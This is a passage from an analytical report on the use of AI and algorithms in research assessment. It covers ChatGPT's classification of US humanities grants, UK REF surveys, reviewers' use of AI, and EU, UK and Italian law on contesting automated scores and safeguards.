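The question to ChatGPT was about a project's subject, not its merit, so a history of slavery might get a yes regardless of its quality. Evidence on how closely language models agree with expert reviewers therefore has little bearing on this case. Testing ChatGPT's answers would have required defining DEI and checking them against the full grant files. Officials made the final decisions, but a one-line answer based on a short summary gave them very little to check.

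The termination letters said that the grants no longer fitted the agency's priorities. They did not mention ChatGPT, so recipients whose projects it had misclassified had no way to discover the error or correct it. The details became public because scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued the government.

On 7 May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that the terminations were unlawful and unconstitutional. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for the classification, but the court held the government responsible for the results of a tool it had chosen to use.

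If the court had accepted the argument, officials could have avoided responsibility for almost any decision by using software to classify cases first. The ruling also means that even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have solved the problem, because the government would still have been using it to apply an unlawful test.

The humanities ruling came about 13 months after the terminations, whereas CRANE promised a new review ten days after the first Times Higher Education report. CRANE's mistake was also easier to fix, because it could assess the same proposals again. A museum that has cancelled an exhibition or let staff go can't fully recover what it lost, even if the money eventually arrives.

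### Searching grants for words

Other US agencies used simpler tools. In court in 2026, agencies described using keyword searches to identify grants for possible termination. NIH uses a text analysis tool to look for projects that may not match its priorities. These tools also classify a project's topic without scoring its quality, so they could flag a grant that reviewers ranked first as easily as one that barely got funded.

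Even a fairly accurate search can produce a list that is mostly wrong if the subject is rare. Suppose an agency has 10,000 grants, of which 500 are about the subject it wants to find. The search correctly flags 90% of those, which is 450, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500, which is 475. More than half of the 925 flagged grants would be mistakes. Somebody who read all of them could correct this, but an agency that ended every flagged grant would cancel 475 projects that were not about the subject.

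A keyword search is easier to check than ChatGPT's answers. Anyone with the keyword list and the grant summary can repeat the search and see which word matched, whereas ChatGPT may answer differently the next time. But outsiders can do this only if the agency publishes the list, voluntarily or under a court order. Knowing which word matched also doesn't show that the match was a good reason to end the grant.

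A published list would also be easy to evade, because a researcher can replace a word without changing the project. The search would then miss more of the grants it was meant to find, while still flagging unrelated ones whose applicants saw no reason to avoid the word. Grant summaries would become less useful to members of the public who want to know what their money pays for.

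## What surveys and interviews found among researchers and universities

Researchers have to ask universities and reviewers about scoring that never reaches the news or the courts. The main UK attempt is *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (Watermeyer, Phipps and colleagues, 2025), a report that Research England commissioned.

### Who took part in the REF-AI study

Between June and September 2025, the team visited 16 institutions across the UK's four nations, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Has generative AI already transformed research assessment*. The institutions included Russell Group universities, specialist institutions and "post-92" universities, most of them former polytechnics. The team held focus groups with more than 200 senior academics and professional staff responsible for the REF, and interviewed 32 REF leads and pro vice-chancellors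 (senior university managers). Separately, about 400 academics and professional staff answered a national online survey.

Gadd and Parsons point out in *Before we automate REF there are three issues* that half the interviewees came from Russell Group universities, which are only about 15% of the institutions in the REF. The interview study found that universities with more money experiment more with AI, so the interviews may exaggerate how much the average university does.

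The survey probably drew a disproportionate number of people with strong views, because publicity tends to attract them. James Loxley, a literature professor at Edinburgh, wrote in Times Higher Education's *Could generative AI improve the REF?* (June 2025) that the survey's questions had "caused quite the kerfuffle". If half of all staff strongly disagreed with some use of AI, and those people were twice as likely as their colleagues to answer, two-thirds of the responses would show strong disagreement. That distortion of 17 percentage points is far larger than the random error of about 5 points in a sample of 400.

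Respondents' opinions of the REF may also have affected their answers about AI. *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers* (2022), based on a national survey from late 2020 and early 2021, found mixed views of the REF's influence, though most researchers believed it had increased the number of outputs.

### What the respondents opposed

Two-thirds of the REF-AI respondents strongly disagreed with universities using AI to help assess outputs internally, and three-quarters strongly disagreed with panels using it to assess outputs. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) also reports that 86% disagreed with panels using AI to help assess impact case studies.

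The University of Bristol reports that strong opposition to AI ranged from 54% to 75% across the different parts of the REF. The 86% who disagreed with using it on case studies must therefore include at least 11% of respondents who disagreed only mildly, so that figure doesn't show that people minded AI more for case studies than for papers. The most popular idea, letting universities use AI to help develop their case studies, had 23% support.

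Opposition was strongest among academics, particularly in the Russell Group, in the arts, humanities and social sciences, and among people who rarely or never used AI. Professional staff and people at post-92 universities were more supportive. Non-users may have underrated the tools because they didn't know them, or avoided them because they had good reasons to distrust them. Historians, at least, had some grounds for worry, since the Gemma model never gave a history article more than three stars.

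It is also unclear which uses of AI respondents were rejecting. "Supporting" an assessment could mean sorting papers by subject or proposing a grade, and someone might welcome one but oppose the other. One reader of the Times Higher Education report wondered how many respondents would have said yes if using AI in the REF could save their jobs.

Other evidence suggests that attitudes do depend on the task. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed answers from 3,785 PhD students in science and medicine about using AI for tasks such as writing articles, designing experiments and tracking the literature. The students didn't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of AI. But the questions were about comfort, and a student can be comfortable using a tool without thinking it legitimate.

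### Quiet use inside universities

In the interviews and focus groups, by contrast, universities were using generative AI "widely – if currently, quietly", according to the University of Bristol. Some used it to find evidence of impact, while others were building their own tools or having AI review and score research. Earney adds in *Generative AI and the REF* that many staff didn't know how much their own institution had used it to prepare for the REF. Earney is a managing director at Jisc, which co-wrote the report.

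These findings are compatible with the survey, because a manager may think something is bound to happen while most of the staff think it shouldn't. The managers didn't all agree either. One pro vice-chancellor compared refusal to putting "our heads in the sand", and another suspected an "AI bubble".

The interviews are good evidence that some universities score research with AI, because managers had little reason to invent a practice that their staff disliked. But the team visited only about a tenth of the institutions in the REF, so the interviews do not reliably show how common the practice is.

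Many participants also expected REF panels to use AI in 2029. *Pause for REFlection*, which Watermeyer, Crick and Phipps wrote while the study was under way, reported a view that this was "a fait accompli". The final rules have since prohibited panel members from using AI to judge quality. At a conference in December 2026, Watermeyer and James Wilsdon both suggested that the ban would become harder to sustain, according to Salmon (2026), in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*.

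### Contesting a score nobody knows about

Researchers cannot contest a score unless they know it exists. A historian whose article got two stars from a language model might hear only that the department had chosen other work, and could then make only a general complaint about not being chosen. With the score and the model's reasons, the historian could point out that the score was based only on the abstract, or that the model had listed an archive as missing when the article discusses it at length.

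Sometimes the university won't know that AI was used either. If a professor who is asked to read 20 articles in a fortnight pastes them into a chatbot and signs the reports, the university would tell the historian, in good faith, that an expert had read the article. Participants in the REF-AI study thought that staff would keep using AI covertly if their institutions discouraged it.

Secret scoring also makes errors hard for the public to find. If 30 universities used the same model and it underrated one kind of history research, they would submit less of it to the national panel. The panel would grade only what it received, so the published results would look normal.

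Universities and funders may have a reason not to disclose that reviewers use AI. In *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?*, Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman sketch a future in which admitting it invites lawsuits, so the authorities ban the practice. Enforcement becomes "patchy and unverifiable", and reviewers' use of AI continues as a "dirty secret". The scenario is hypothetical, but the incentive is real. Disclosure gives researchers something to appeal against, which is a good reason to require it but also a reason to expect universities to avoid it.

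### Open use or refusal

Watermeyer and colleagues think that people will keep using AI whatever the rules are, so its use should be open. They want every university to publish a policy, and they want national oversight and perhaps a shared AI platform for the whole sector. Otherwise, they argue, rich universities will build good tools while poorer ones make do with public chatbots. Watermeyer calls generative AI a potential "game-changer" that could make assessment cheaper and fairer, but says it is not a complete solution and could create new bureaucracy. Earney also argues for disclosure, on grounds of trust. Jisc provides digital services to universities, so it could benefit from a shared platform.

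Caroline and Lee Clewley, who work on AI at Imperial College London and a drug discovery company, argued in the Times Higher Education debate that banning AI leads people to use it in secret. They proposed a single audited system for the REF that would record every automated step and leave the core judgements to experts. Universities could test their submissions on it beforehand, which would remove the incentive to build private tools. But if the system produced anything like a score, a university could keep rewriting its environment statement until the score stopped rising.

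Loxley objects to delegating the grading of outputs to AI, because grading depends on "ineliminably human judgement" and the technology "is not thinking and knows nothing". Loxley does accept that academics will have to learn to live with AI, and sees little use in a blanket ban on it in research or teaching. Caroline Ball, a librarian at the University of Derby, objects on grounds of fairness. A system trained on past research could mark down new topics, and the work of people whom academia has already marginalised, simply because there is less precedent for it. Ball thinks a purpose-built system could in theory correct for this but would probably cost more than it saved, and that commercial tools would hand an academic responsibility to companies with other priorities.

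Better models might eventually resolve Ball's objection, if tests showed that they treated new topics fairly, but not Loxley's, which applies even to accurate grades from a machine. Survey respondents could "strongly disagree" for either reason, so funders can't use the REF-AI percentages to work out how much of the opposition would fade as accuracy improved.

Gadd and Parsons, of Loughborough University, object to treating an automated REF as inevitable without asking whether it is desirable, though they don't reject AI. The REF-AI report recommends that human experts confirm the final judgements. Gadd and Parsons ask who will be able to do that in the 2040s if panel members have spent years overseeing machines and stopped reading deeply in their fields.

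They also fear "metrics-by-stealth", meaning that indicators the REF has kept out of most subjects could return through an AI tool. According to the passage they quote from the report, interviewees seldom mentioned DORA or CoARA, two international initiatives for reforming research assessment that oppose overreliance on journal and citation indicators. Managers may see no conflict, or the interviewers may not have raised the subject. Opposition to AI also does not imply support for citation counts. A researcher who strongly disagrees with AI grading might dislike being hired on an h-index just as much, or might prefer it because anyone can check the calculation.

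### Reviewers who use AI against the rules

Part of the dispute depends on whether a ban reduces the use of AI or only hides it. Journals offer some evidence, because many of them restrict AI in peer review. In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), 113 of 348 physical scientists (32%) said they had used AI to help with reviewing, which IOP's policy doesn't allow. The table shows how they had used it, and respondents could choose more than one answer.

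| Use of AI in reviewing | Number | Share of all 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing a finished review | 73 | 21% |
| Summarising or digesting the article | 46 | 13% |
| Translating a review into English | 30 | 9% |
| Expanding notes into a longer review | 15 | 4% |
| Asking for a review of part of the article | 6 | 2% |
| Asking for a review of the full article | 6 | 2% |

IOP Publishing correctly concludes that current policies are not preventing widespread use of AI, but without a comparison with journals that allow it, the survey can't show whether the policies reduce its use. Some of this use may also have been within the rules, since many publishers let reviewers polish their language with AI if they disclose it. Very few people admitted to having AI write the review. By contrast, Rushforth and colleagues report that the ICLR conference, which permitted AI, found that 21% of its 76,000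 reviews for 2026 were written entirely by AI. This difference is weak evidence that rules restrain the most serious uses, because one figure comes from what reviewers admitted and the other from examining reviews in a different field.

The same IOP survey found that 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on their paper, and 42% would be unhappy if a reviewer used it to augment one. IOP Publishing suggests that researchers may be more comfortable using AI on other people's work than having it used on their own. The figures don't establish this, because the 32% who had used AI could all be among the 58% who didn't object to augmented reports.

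A larger survey, of 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025, found that 53% of reviewers used AI, according to *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025). The survey comes from Frontiers, a publisher that promotes its own AI-supported peer review. The gap from IOP's 32% may reflect who answered more than how reviewers behave. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) gives Frontiers' figures as 77% in China and 31% in North America, so a sample split equally between the two would give 54%.

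Surveys of journal reviewing don't measure the behaviour of grant reviewers, who often face stricter rules. DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) found that most funders forbid reviewers to put any part of an application into an AI system. Under that rule, reviewers can't even use AI to summarise an application for themselves, because doing so exposes a confidential proposal. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), one researcher worried about breaking a non-disclosure agreement "the very second I upload a document". Other respondents described using AI to summarise the papers they were reviewing.

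### Acceptance and accuracy

People may answer differently once they have seen an AI review. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 56% of machine-learning researchers opposed official AI-generated reviews and 44% supported them. The AI conference AAAI then gave its participants such reviews and surveyed them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports strong support across 5,834 responses, but people who liked the reviews may have been more likely to reply, and one person could respond about several reviews. The questions in the two surveys also differed, and an author can find AI comments useful without wanting them to count officially.

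*A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026) found little support among astronomers for excluding AI from journals entirely, and strong opposition to using it in every part of the editorial process. Their priorities included clear policies and telling authors when a journal uses AI to review their work.

These opinions don't show whether automated scores are accurate. Researchers might accept an inaccurate system because it is quick and polite, or reject an accurate one on principle. For decades, their grant applications have been judged by human reviewers who agree with one another only weakly. According to Salmon, Catriona Firth of Research England nevertheless wants any future system to be both robust and "widely perceived to be robust", and thought that perceptions could limit the use of AI in the REF more than the models' abilities would.

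Perceptions may have changed since most of these surveys. In 2025 IOP Publishing wrote that publicly available chatbots couldn't do high-level logical reasoning. A year later, a reviewing system built on GPT-5.5 found most of the errors that researchers had planted in test papers. The share of IOP's respondents who expected AI to have a positive effect on peer review rose from 29% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, but the first survey had 3,046 respondents and the second about 350, from a different population, so the rise could reflect who replied.

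## What the law lets a scored researcher know and contest

Suppose a biologist at a public university applies for promotion. Software bought from an outside company scores the application 41 out of 100, and a committee that has seen the score rejects the application. The biologist may want to know whether software was involved, why the score was low, whether a person will review the decision and whether a court can overturn it.

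Few courts have ruled on the scoring of research. The leading European cases are about a loan, a phone contract and the posting of schoolteachers. The rules in those cases are settled law, but applying them to scored researchers is mostly inference.

### When a score counts as a decision

The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The processing doesn't have to involve AI, so a spreadsheet that applies an h-index threshold could qualify.

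An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A promotion decision is probably significant enough. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, and its definition of profiling includes analysing someone's performance at work. The requirement that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing is harder to meet, because a committee voted on the biologist's application.

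The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, dealt with a similar difficulty in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

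The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the refusal counted as a decision, the woman might not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the lender generally wouldn't have the information. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

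By analogy, a company that sells scores to universities could count as making decisions about the biologist if committees nearly always follow the scores. The same might be true of a database that supplies h-indexes to a board with a fixed threshold. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The biologist would need similar evidence about promotion committees, and universities hold most of it. The ruling may also help less if a university builds its own software, because the court was worried about gaps that arise when one organisation scores and another decides.

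### Being told and getting reasons

If Article 22 applies, the university must tell the biologist, without waiting for a request, that it makes automated decisions, and must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR requires this "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so if a committee really made the decision, the university has a fair argument that it need not explain the software.

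The biologist can still ask for a copy of any personal data the university holds about them. In 2017 the CJEU ruled in a trainee accountant's case that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. A score for the biologist's application looks very similar, so a university in the EU or the UK would probably have to disclose it. The right to ask helps only people who think to use it, and only while the score exists, so researchers can't use it to get the REF scores that the UK funding bodies destroyed.

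A score alone doesn't explain much. The leading case on explaining automated decisions began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. According to the judgment on BAILII, an online law library, the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that, to check the result, she needed the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores from the same period.

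In 2025 the CJEU ruled that a woman scored by a firm was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. According to the court's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because people could not easily understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

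A university could easily meet that standard for a citation threshold by telling a candidate with an h-index of 11 that 12 would have been enough. Meeting it for a language model's score would be much harder. The university could change parts of the application and score it again, but the score might also vary between runs of the same text. It could send the biologist the reasons the model wrote, but the ruling requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, which is a good argument against accepting generated reasons on their own.

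The software company may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion. The company must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which balances the competing interests. The biologist might therefore receive only a summary, even if a judge sees the scoring weights.

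### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

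A UK university may now let software alone reject the biologist, though stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The university must give the biologist information about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The SCHUFA ruling came after the UK left the EU, so UK courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

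The UK government also publishes records of algorithmic tools used in the public sector, under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government policy, not statute, requires central departments and some other public bodies to publish these records. UKRI would probably have to publish one if it used AI to sort applications, but the requirement doesn't extend to universities. Each record describes a tool in general, so researchers couldn't learn about their own scores even from a complete register.

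### Human checks in name only

The UK safeguards apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", which gives organisations a reason to describe their human checks as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined such descriptions in automated recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it covered believed their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers.

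In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates candidates red, amber or green. A manager concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager formally makes them. It also doesn't count the work of experts who helped design the scoring as human involvement in the decision, because they did it long before anyone applied.

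A single competition can therefore contain both kinds of decision. If a promotion committee reads 40 of 200 applications properly and only clicks through the other 160, the ICO's approach would give those 160 applicants the right to contest an automated decision. The ICO was writing about recruitment, but its reasoning should also apply to promotions.

An unsuccessful candidate can't see how carefully the committee read the file. Frequent overruling of the software is evidence that the committee influences the outcome, but rare overruling is ambiguous. The "la Caixa" Foundation's checkers overrule the models often enough to show that they have an influence. If they had put back almost none of the proposals the models screened out, they might have been approving the results without scrutiny, or they might have read every proposal and agreed that it was weak.

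It would be hard to find meaningful human involvement in CRANE's triage, because nobody read the rejected proposals. But the safeguards also apply only to decisions that significantly affect a person, and funders usually award grants to universities, not to the researchers who apply. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO's draft guidance treats significance as dependent on context. Being refused a fellowship that pays the applicant's salary would more easily count as significant than being refused a small project grant like CRANE's.

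The ICO's interpretation carries weight, but a court could disagree with it. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was open for consultation until 29 May and will feed into a statutory code of practice. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and these could widen or narrow researchers' rights.

### The AI Act and the employment category

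The EU's AI Act could help a researcher even when a human committee's vote removes their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk AI system to make, or help make, decisions about them. People significantly affected by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

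Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The employment entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers recruitment, promotion and performance evaluation. The table shows how that entry applies to research.

| Use of an AI system | In the employment category? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for a lectureship | Yes | Listed in the Act |
| Scoring staff for promotion | Yes | Listed in the Act |
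| Scoring a lecturer's papers for an annual performance review | Very probably | Inference from the entry on performance |
| Choosing fellows whose award pays their salary | Arguable | Inference, because it resembles hiring |
| Screening applications for project grants | Probably not | Inference, because the applicant isn't seeking a job |
| Dividing block funding among universities | Probably not | Inference, because it doesn't assess workers |

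The list has no separate entry for research grants. It does include essential public benefits and services, but a project grant is hard to describe as one. If this reading is right, the Act protects the biologist seeking promotion better than a colleague whose grant application is rejected by the same model.

The Act exempts some listed systems from the high-risk label, for example if they do only a narrow preparatory task. A developer that uses this exemption must document its assessment and register the system. Systems that profile individuals don't qualify, so software that scores the biologist's performance probably wouldn't either.

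These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other uses on the list. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the biologist's university counts as a public authority and doesn't significantly change its software's design, the rules might not apply to that software until August 2030.

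The amendment also allows organisations to process sensitive data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias in AI systems that aren't high-risk. A funder could therefore use data on applicants' ethnicity to check its screening tool for bias, subject to strict conditions. The amendment doesn't require funders to do this, and it gives applicants no right to see the results.

### Italy's teachers and the unknown algorithm

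Italian judges reached a stronger result through administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. After a 2015 law launched a mass recruitment of teachers, an algorithm assigned them to posts. It sent some upper secondary teachers from the Bari area to lower secondary schools in provinces far from home, to teach subjects they had never taught. Weeks later, lower-ranked colleagues got the kind of job the Bari teachers had wanted, close to home.

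The teachers lost in a lower court in 2016 but won before Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2019, judgment n. 2270). The court said that public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate large, repetitive procedures with objective criteria, but it treated the software as an administrative act, subject to the same principles as any other. Citizens must be able to find out who made the algorithm and how, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. The public body must also translate the technical formula into a rule that citizens and judges can understand.

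The judges said that courts must be able to review the whole process, from building the software to entering the data. It was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and they held that this alone was enough to invalidate the procedure. So the teachers, unlike most people harmed by a secret score, didn't have to find the error in a system they couldn't inspect.

In December, the Consiglio di Stato (2019) considered another dispute over an algorithm, which had decided teachers' transfers. Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, draws three principles from the Italian cases: transparency, non-discrimination and "non-exclusivity", meaning that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision.

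Applied to public research funding, this approach would favour simple formulas. Norway's publication points and the Italian habilitation's citation thresholds would easily pass the transparency test, whatever their other faults. A ministry that used a commercial language model to grade research would struggle to explain how the model weighed originality against rigour, or which data had influenced its grades.

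In the April judgment, the judges also said that public bodies can't delegate discretion to software, and grading research involves a great deal of discretion. But in December they saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. Italian law therefore doesn't clearly forbid an AI grader, though a ministry that used one would have to explain a lot about it.

### What a successful challenge achieves

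Data protection law can get the biologist an explanation, a human review and perhaps compensation, but it doesn't provide a right to the promotion. To have the decision annulled, the biologist would normally have to go to an administrative court or, in the UK, seek judicial review if public law covers the dispute. Many disputes between universities and their staff are contractual and go to other courts or tribunals.

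Judges are also reluctant to review academics' judgements. In a student's case against a university in Lincolnshire in 2000, the English Court of Appeal said that courts shouldn't decide questions of academic judgement. They may check whether a university followed its own rules, but they won't normally decide whether a paper deserved four stars. The Italian judges likewise described their review of an algorithm as similar in scope to their review of a human decision. The US court in the humanities grants case found the terminations unlawful without having to judge the projects' quality.

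It is unsettled whether courts should defer in the same way to a score that no academic has checked. The usual justification for deference is that academics know more about the subject than judges do. If the biologist could show that the committee had adopted the software's score without checking it, that justification would largely no longer apply.

The Italian teachers kept the posts the ministry had given them after an interim court order, because their rankings and preferences showed where they should have been assigned. Research assessment rarely has such a clear right answer, so a researcher who wins a challenge will more often get a second assessment, and by then the funder may have spent the money.

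Universities need other remedies, because the GDPR protects only individuals. A university that loses block funding because a formula missed 300 of its papers can't demand an explanation under Article 15 or invoke Article 22. It would have to argue under administrative law that the ministry had misapplied the formula or adopted an unlawful one. It may still be better placed than the biologist, since it usually has lawyers, its own publication records and a published formula to check them against. The Italian transparency principle could also help, because it doesn't depend on personal data.

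Private foundations are often exempt from administrative law but still subject to data protection law. The "la Caixa" Foundation's rule against appeals couldn't override an applicant's right to contest a decision that fell under Article 22 of the GDPR. But the foundation's human checks are probably meaningful enough to put its rejections outside that article.

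## Safeguards proposed, adopted and tested

Funders and universities have proposed or adopted many safeguards but have rarely compared decisions made with a safeguard to those made without it. The table shows what kind of support each safeguard has.

| Failure | Safeguard | Main support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of indicators | Agreements to limit journal metrics and the h-index | Argument |
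| Opacity | Published criteria, open citation data, records of AI use | Argument |
| False claims | Audits | Theory |
| Misplaced delegation | Bans on reviewers using AI | Argument |
| Misplaced delegation | AI comments on a review that a person has already written | A large randomised trial |
| Untested tools | Manipulation tests and trials on past applications | Experiments, mostly outside funders |
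| Too many applications | Limits on applications | Before-and-after figures |
| Too many applications | Review by fellow applicants | Trials and a laboratory experiment |
| False precision near the funding line | Partial lotteries | Theory, surveys and use by several funders |

### Agreements on indicators

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks funders and universities to stop using journal-based measures to judge individual articles or researchers. Its main target is the journal impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. If one of a journal's ten articles gets 91 citations and the other nine get one each, the average is 10, and all ten authors can say they published in a journal with that score.

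The Leiden Manifesto (2015), by Diana Hicks and four other specialists, accepts indicators under certain conditions. Two of its ten principles are that researchers should be able to check the data used to assess them, and that assessors should update indicators because people adapt to them. *The Metric Tide*, the review that found indicators too weak to replace the REF panels, groups similar advice under robustness, humility, transparency, diversity and reflexivity. Humility means using numbers to support expert judgement, and reflexivity means watching for side effects.

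More than 700 organisations have signed the 2022 European agreement that led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). Signatories commit to relying mainly on qualitative judgement, giving up inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index, and publishing their plans for change. DORA's core recommendation wouldn't rule out a promotion threshold based on the h-index, because the h-index doesn't depend on the journal, but such a threshold is much harder to reconcile with the CoARA agreement. ANVUR, the agency responsible for Italy's citation counts, joined the coalition, but candidates continued to face thresholds because ministerial decrees set them.

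There is little good evidence that signing DORA changes practice. In 2019, six years after DORA appeared, Erin McKiernan and colleagues published an analysis of promotion documents from universities in the United States and Canada. The impact factor or a similar term appeared in documents from 40% of the research-intensive universities, and most universities that mentioned it supported its use. The practice had survived, but the study didn't compare signatories with other universities. A better test would follow both groups from before the signatories signed until afterwards. It would look at who got promoted as well as the documents, because a committee can delete the impact factor from its forms and still prefer candidates with papers in *Nature*.

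Qualitative assessment takes longer than algorithmic scoring, and researchers can game it too. Many funders now ask for a narrative CV, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose. Self-citation won't improve a narrative CV, but applicants can use a language model to write a persuasive one in seconds.

The agreements also predate most use of language models in assessment, and people disagree about how they apply. Watermeyer and colleagues report that some see generative AI as contrary to CoARA's terms. A supporter of AI could answer that a model that reads the article is closer to qualitative judgement than a citation count is. Because the agreement emphasises peer review, that answer is hard to accept if the model grades alone, but easier if it assists a reviewer.

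### Making scores checkable

Publishing a formula lets people recompute their scores, as under Norway's system. Grades from expert panels can't be recomputed this way. According to its final guidance, REF 2029 will instead publish the panels' criteria well before submissions are due and redacted minutes of their meetings after the results. It will send the reasons for each department's grades confidentially to the head of the university.

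Universities can't appeal. The funding bodies considered allowing appeals and concluded that the process is no less robust without them. That may be true of the results as a whole, but it doesn't help a department whose panel misread its work.

Roberts reports that universities will have to be able to show that each output is eligible and why they placed it in a particular subject. Audit guidance is due in spring 2027, according to REF 2029. An audit can establish whether someone had a contract, but not whether an article deserved four stars, so it is better suited to detecting borrowed affiliations than abstracts reworded to score well with an algorithm.

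Random audits need large penalties to deter anyone who cares only about money. Suppose a false claim earns a university £10,000 and auditors check 5% of claims. The university keeps the money in 95% of cases, so the penalty in the other 5% has to exceed £190,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If warning signs let auditors check half of the false claims, a penalty of just over £10,000 is enough. The warning signs will also flag some honest people, such as the Italian researcher whose co-author self-cited heavily, so audits have to give people a chance to explain.

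Open citation data would let outsiders do some of this checking. Italy took its counts from Scopus and Web of Science, which charge for access. OpenAlex, a free index launched in 2022, covers much of the same literature, and Leiden University has used it since 2024 for a version of its university ranking that anyone can recompute. However, open records can have missing references or wrong affiliations. An index that accepts more kinds of document is also easier to fill with fake ones, as the invented scientist with 380 Google Scholar citations showed.

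For AI tools, the equivalent would be a record of each use, listing the model, its instructions, its input, its output and who acted on the result. Software can create most of this record automatically. The published policies that the REF-AI report recommended would reveal less than these records.

Some universities already have such policies. LSE's *Use of AI in REF preparations* allows staff to use AI to find eligible outputs and draft impact case studies, but requires "substantive human intervention" afterwards. The University of Liverpool also allows AI to help match reviewers to outputs. The historian whose article got two stars could learn from a policy what colleagues were allowed to do, but would need a record to find out what they did with that article.

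A duty to record AI use may lead some people to hide it, and it is hard to define which uses the duty should cover. According to the organisation DORA, funders at meetings in March 2026 pointed out that ordinary office software now includes AI features.

In *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, UKRI expects applicants to disclose substantive uses, such as generating an abstract, but not minor ones, such as improving the English or cutting the word count. Disclosure doesn't affect the assessment, and reviewers may not speculate about whether an applicant used AI. This removes a reason to hide AI use. However, an applicant who has a model reword a finished abstract until it scores better could call that improving the English and not disclose it.

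### Rules that keep judgement with reviewers

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, has the clearest rule against delegating judgement to AI. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this non-delegation rule from confidentiality, which bars reviewers from sending a proposal to an outside system such as ChatGPT. Under the non-delegation rule, reviewers may not have any AI system understand or evaluate a proposal for them, even if nothing leaves their computer. They therefore can't use a private model to summarise a proposal instead of reading it in full, or to write a first draft of the review.

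Other funders set different limits. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, and from entering content from applications or critiques into online tools. The table compares the three rules. Some entries are inferences, because the funders don't all discuss the same cases.

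| What the reviewer does | ERC | UKRI | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes a proposal into a public chatbot | No | No | No |
| Has a private model summarise it | No | No | No |
| Asks AI what the review has missed | No | No | No |
| Polishes a review with an online tool | Yes, without proposal content or personal data | Yes, on similar terms | No |
| Uses AI to search for background on the topic | Yes | Apparently not | Unclear |

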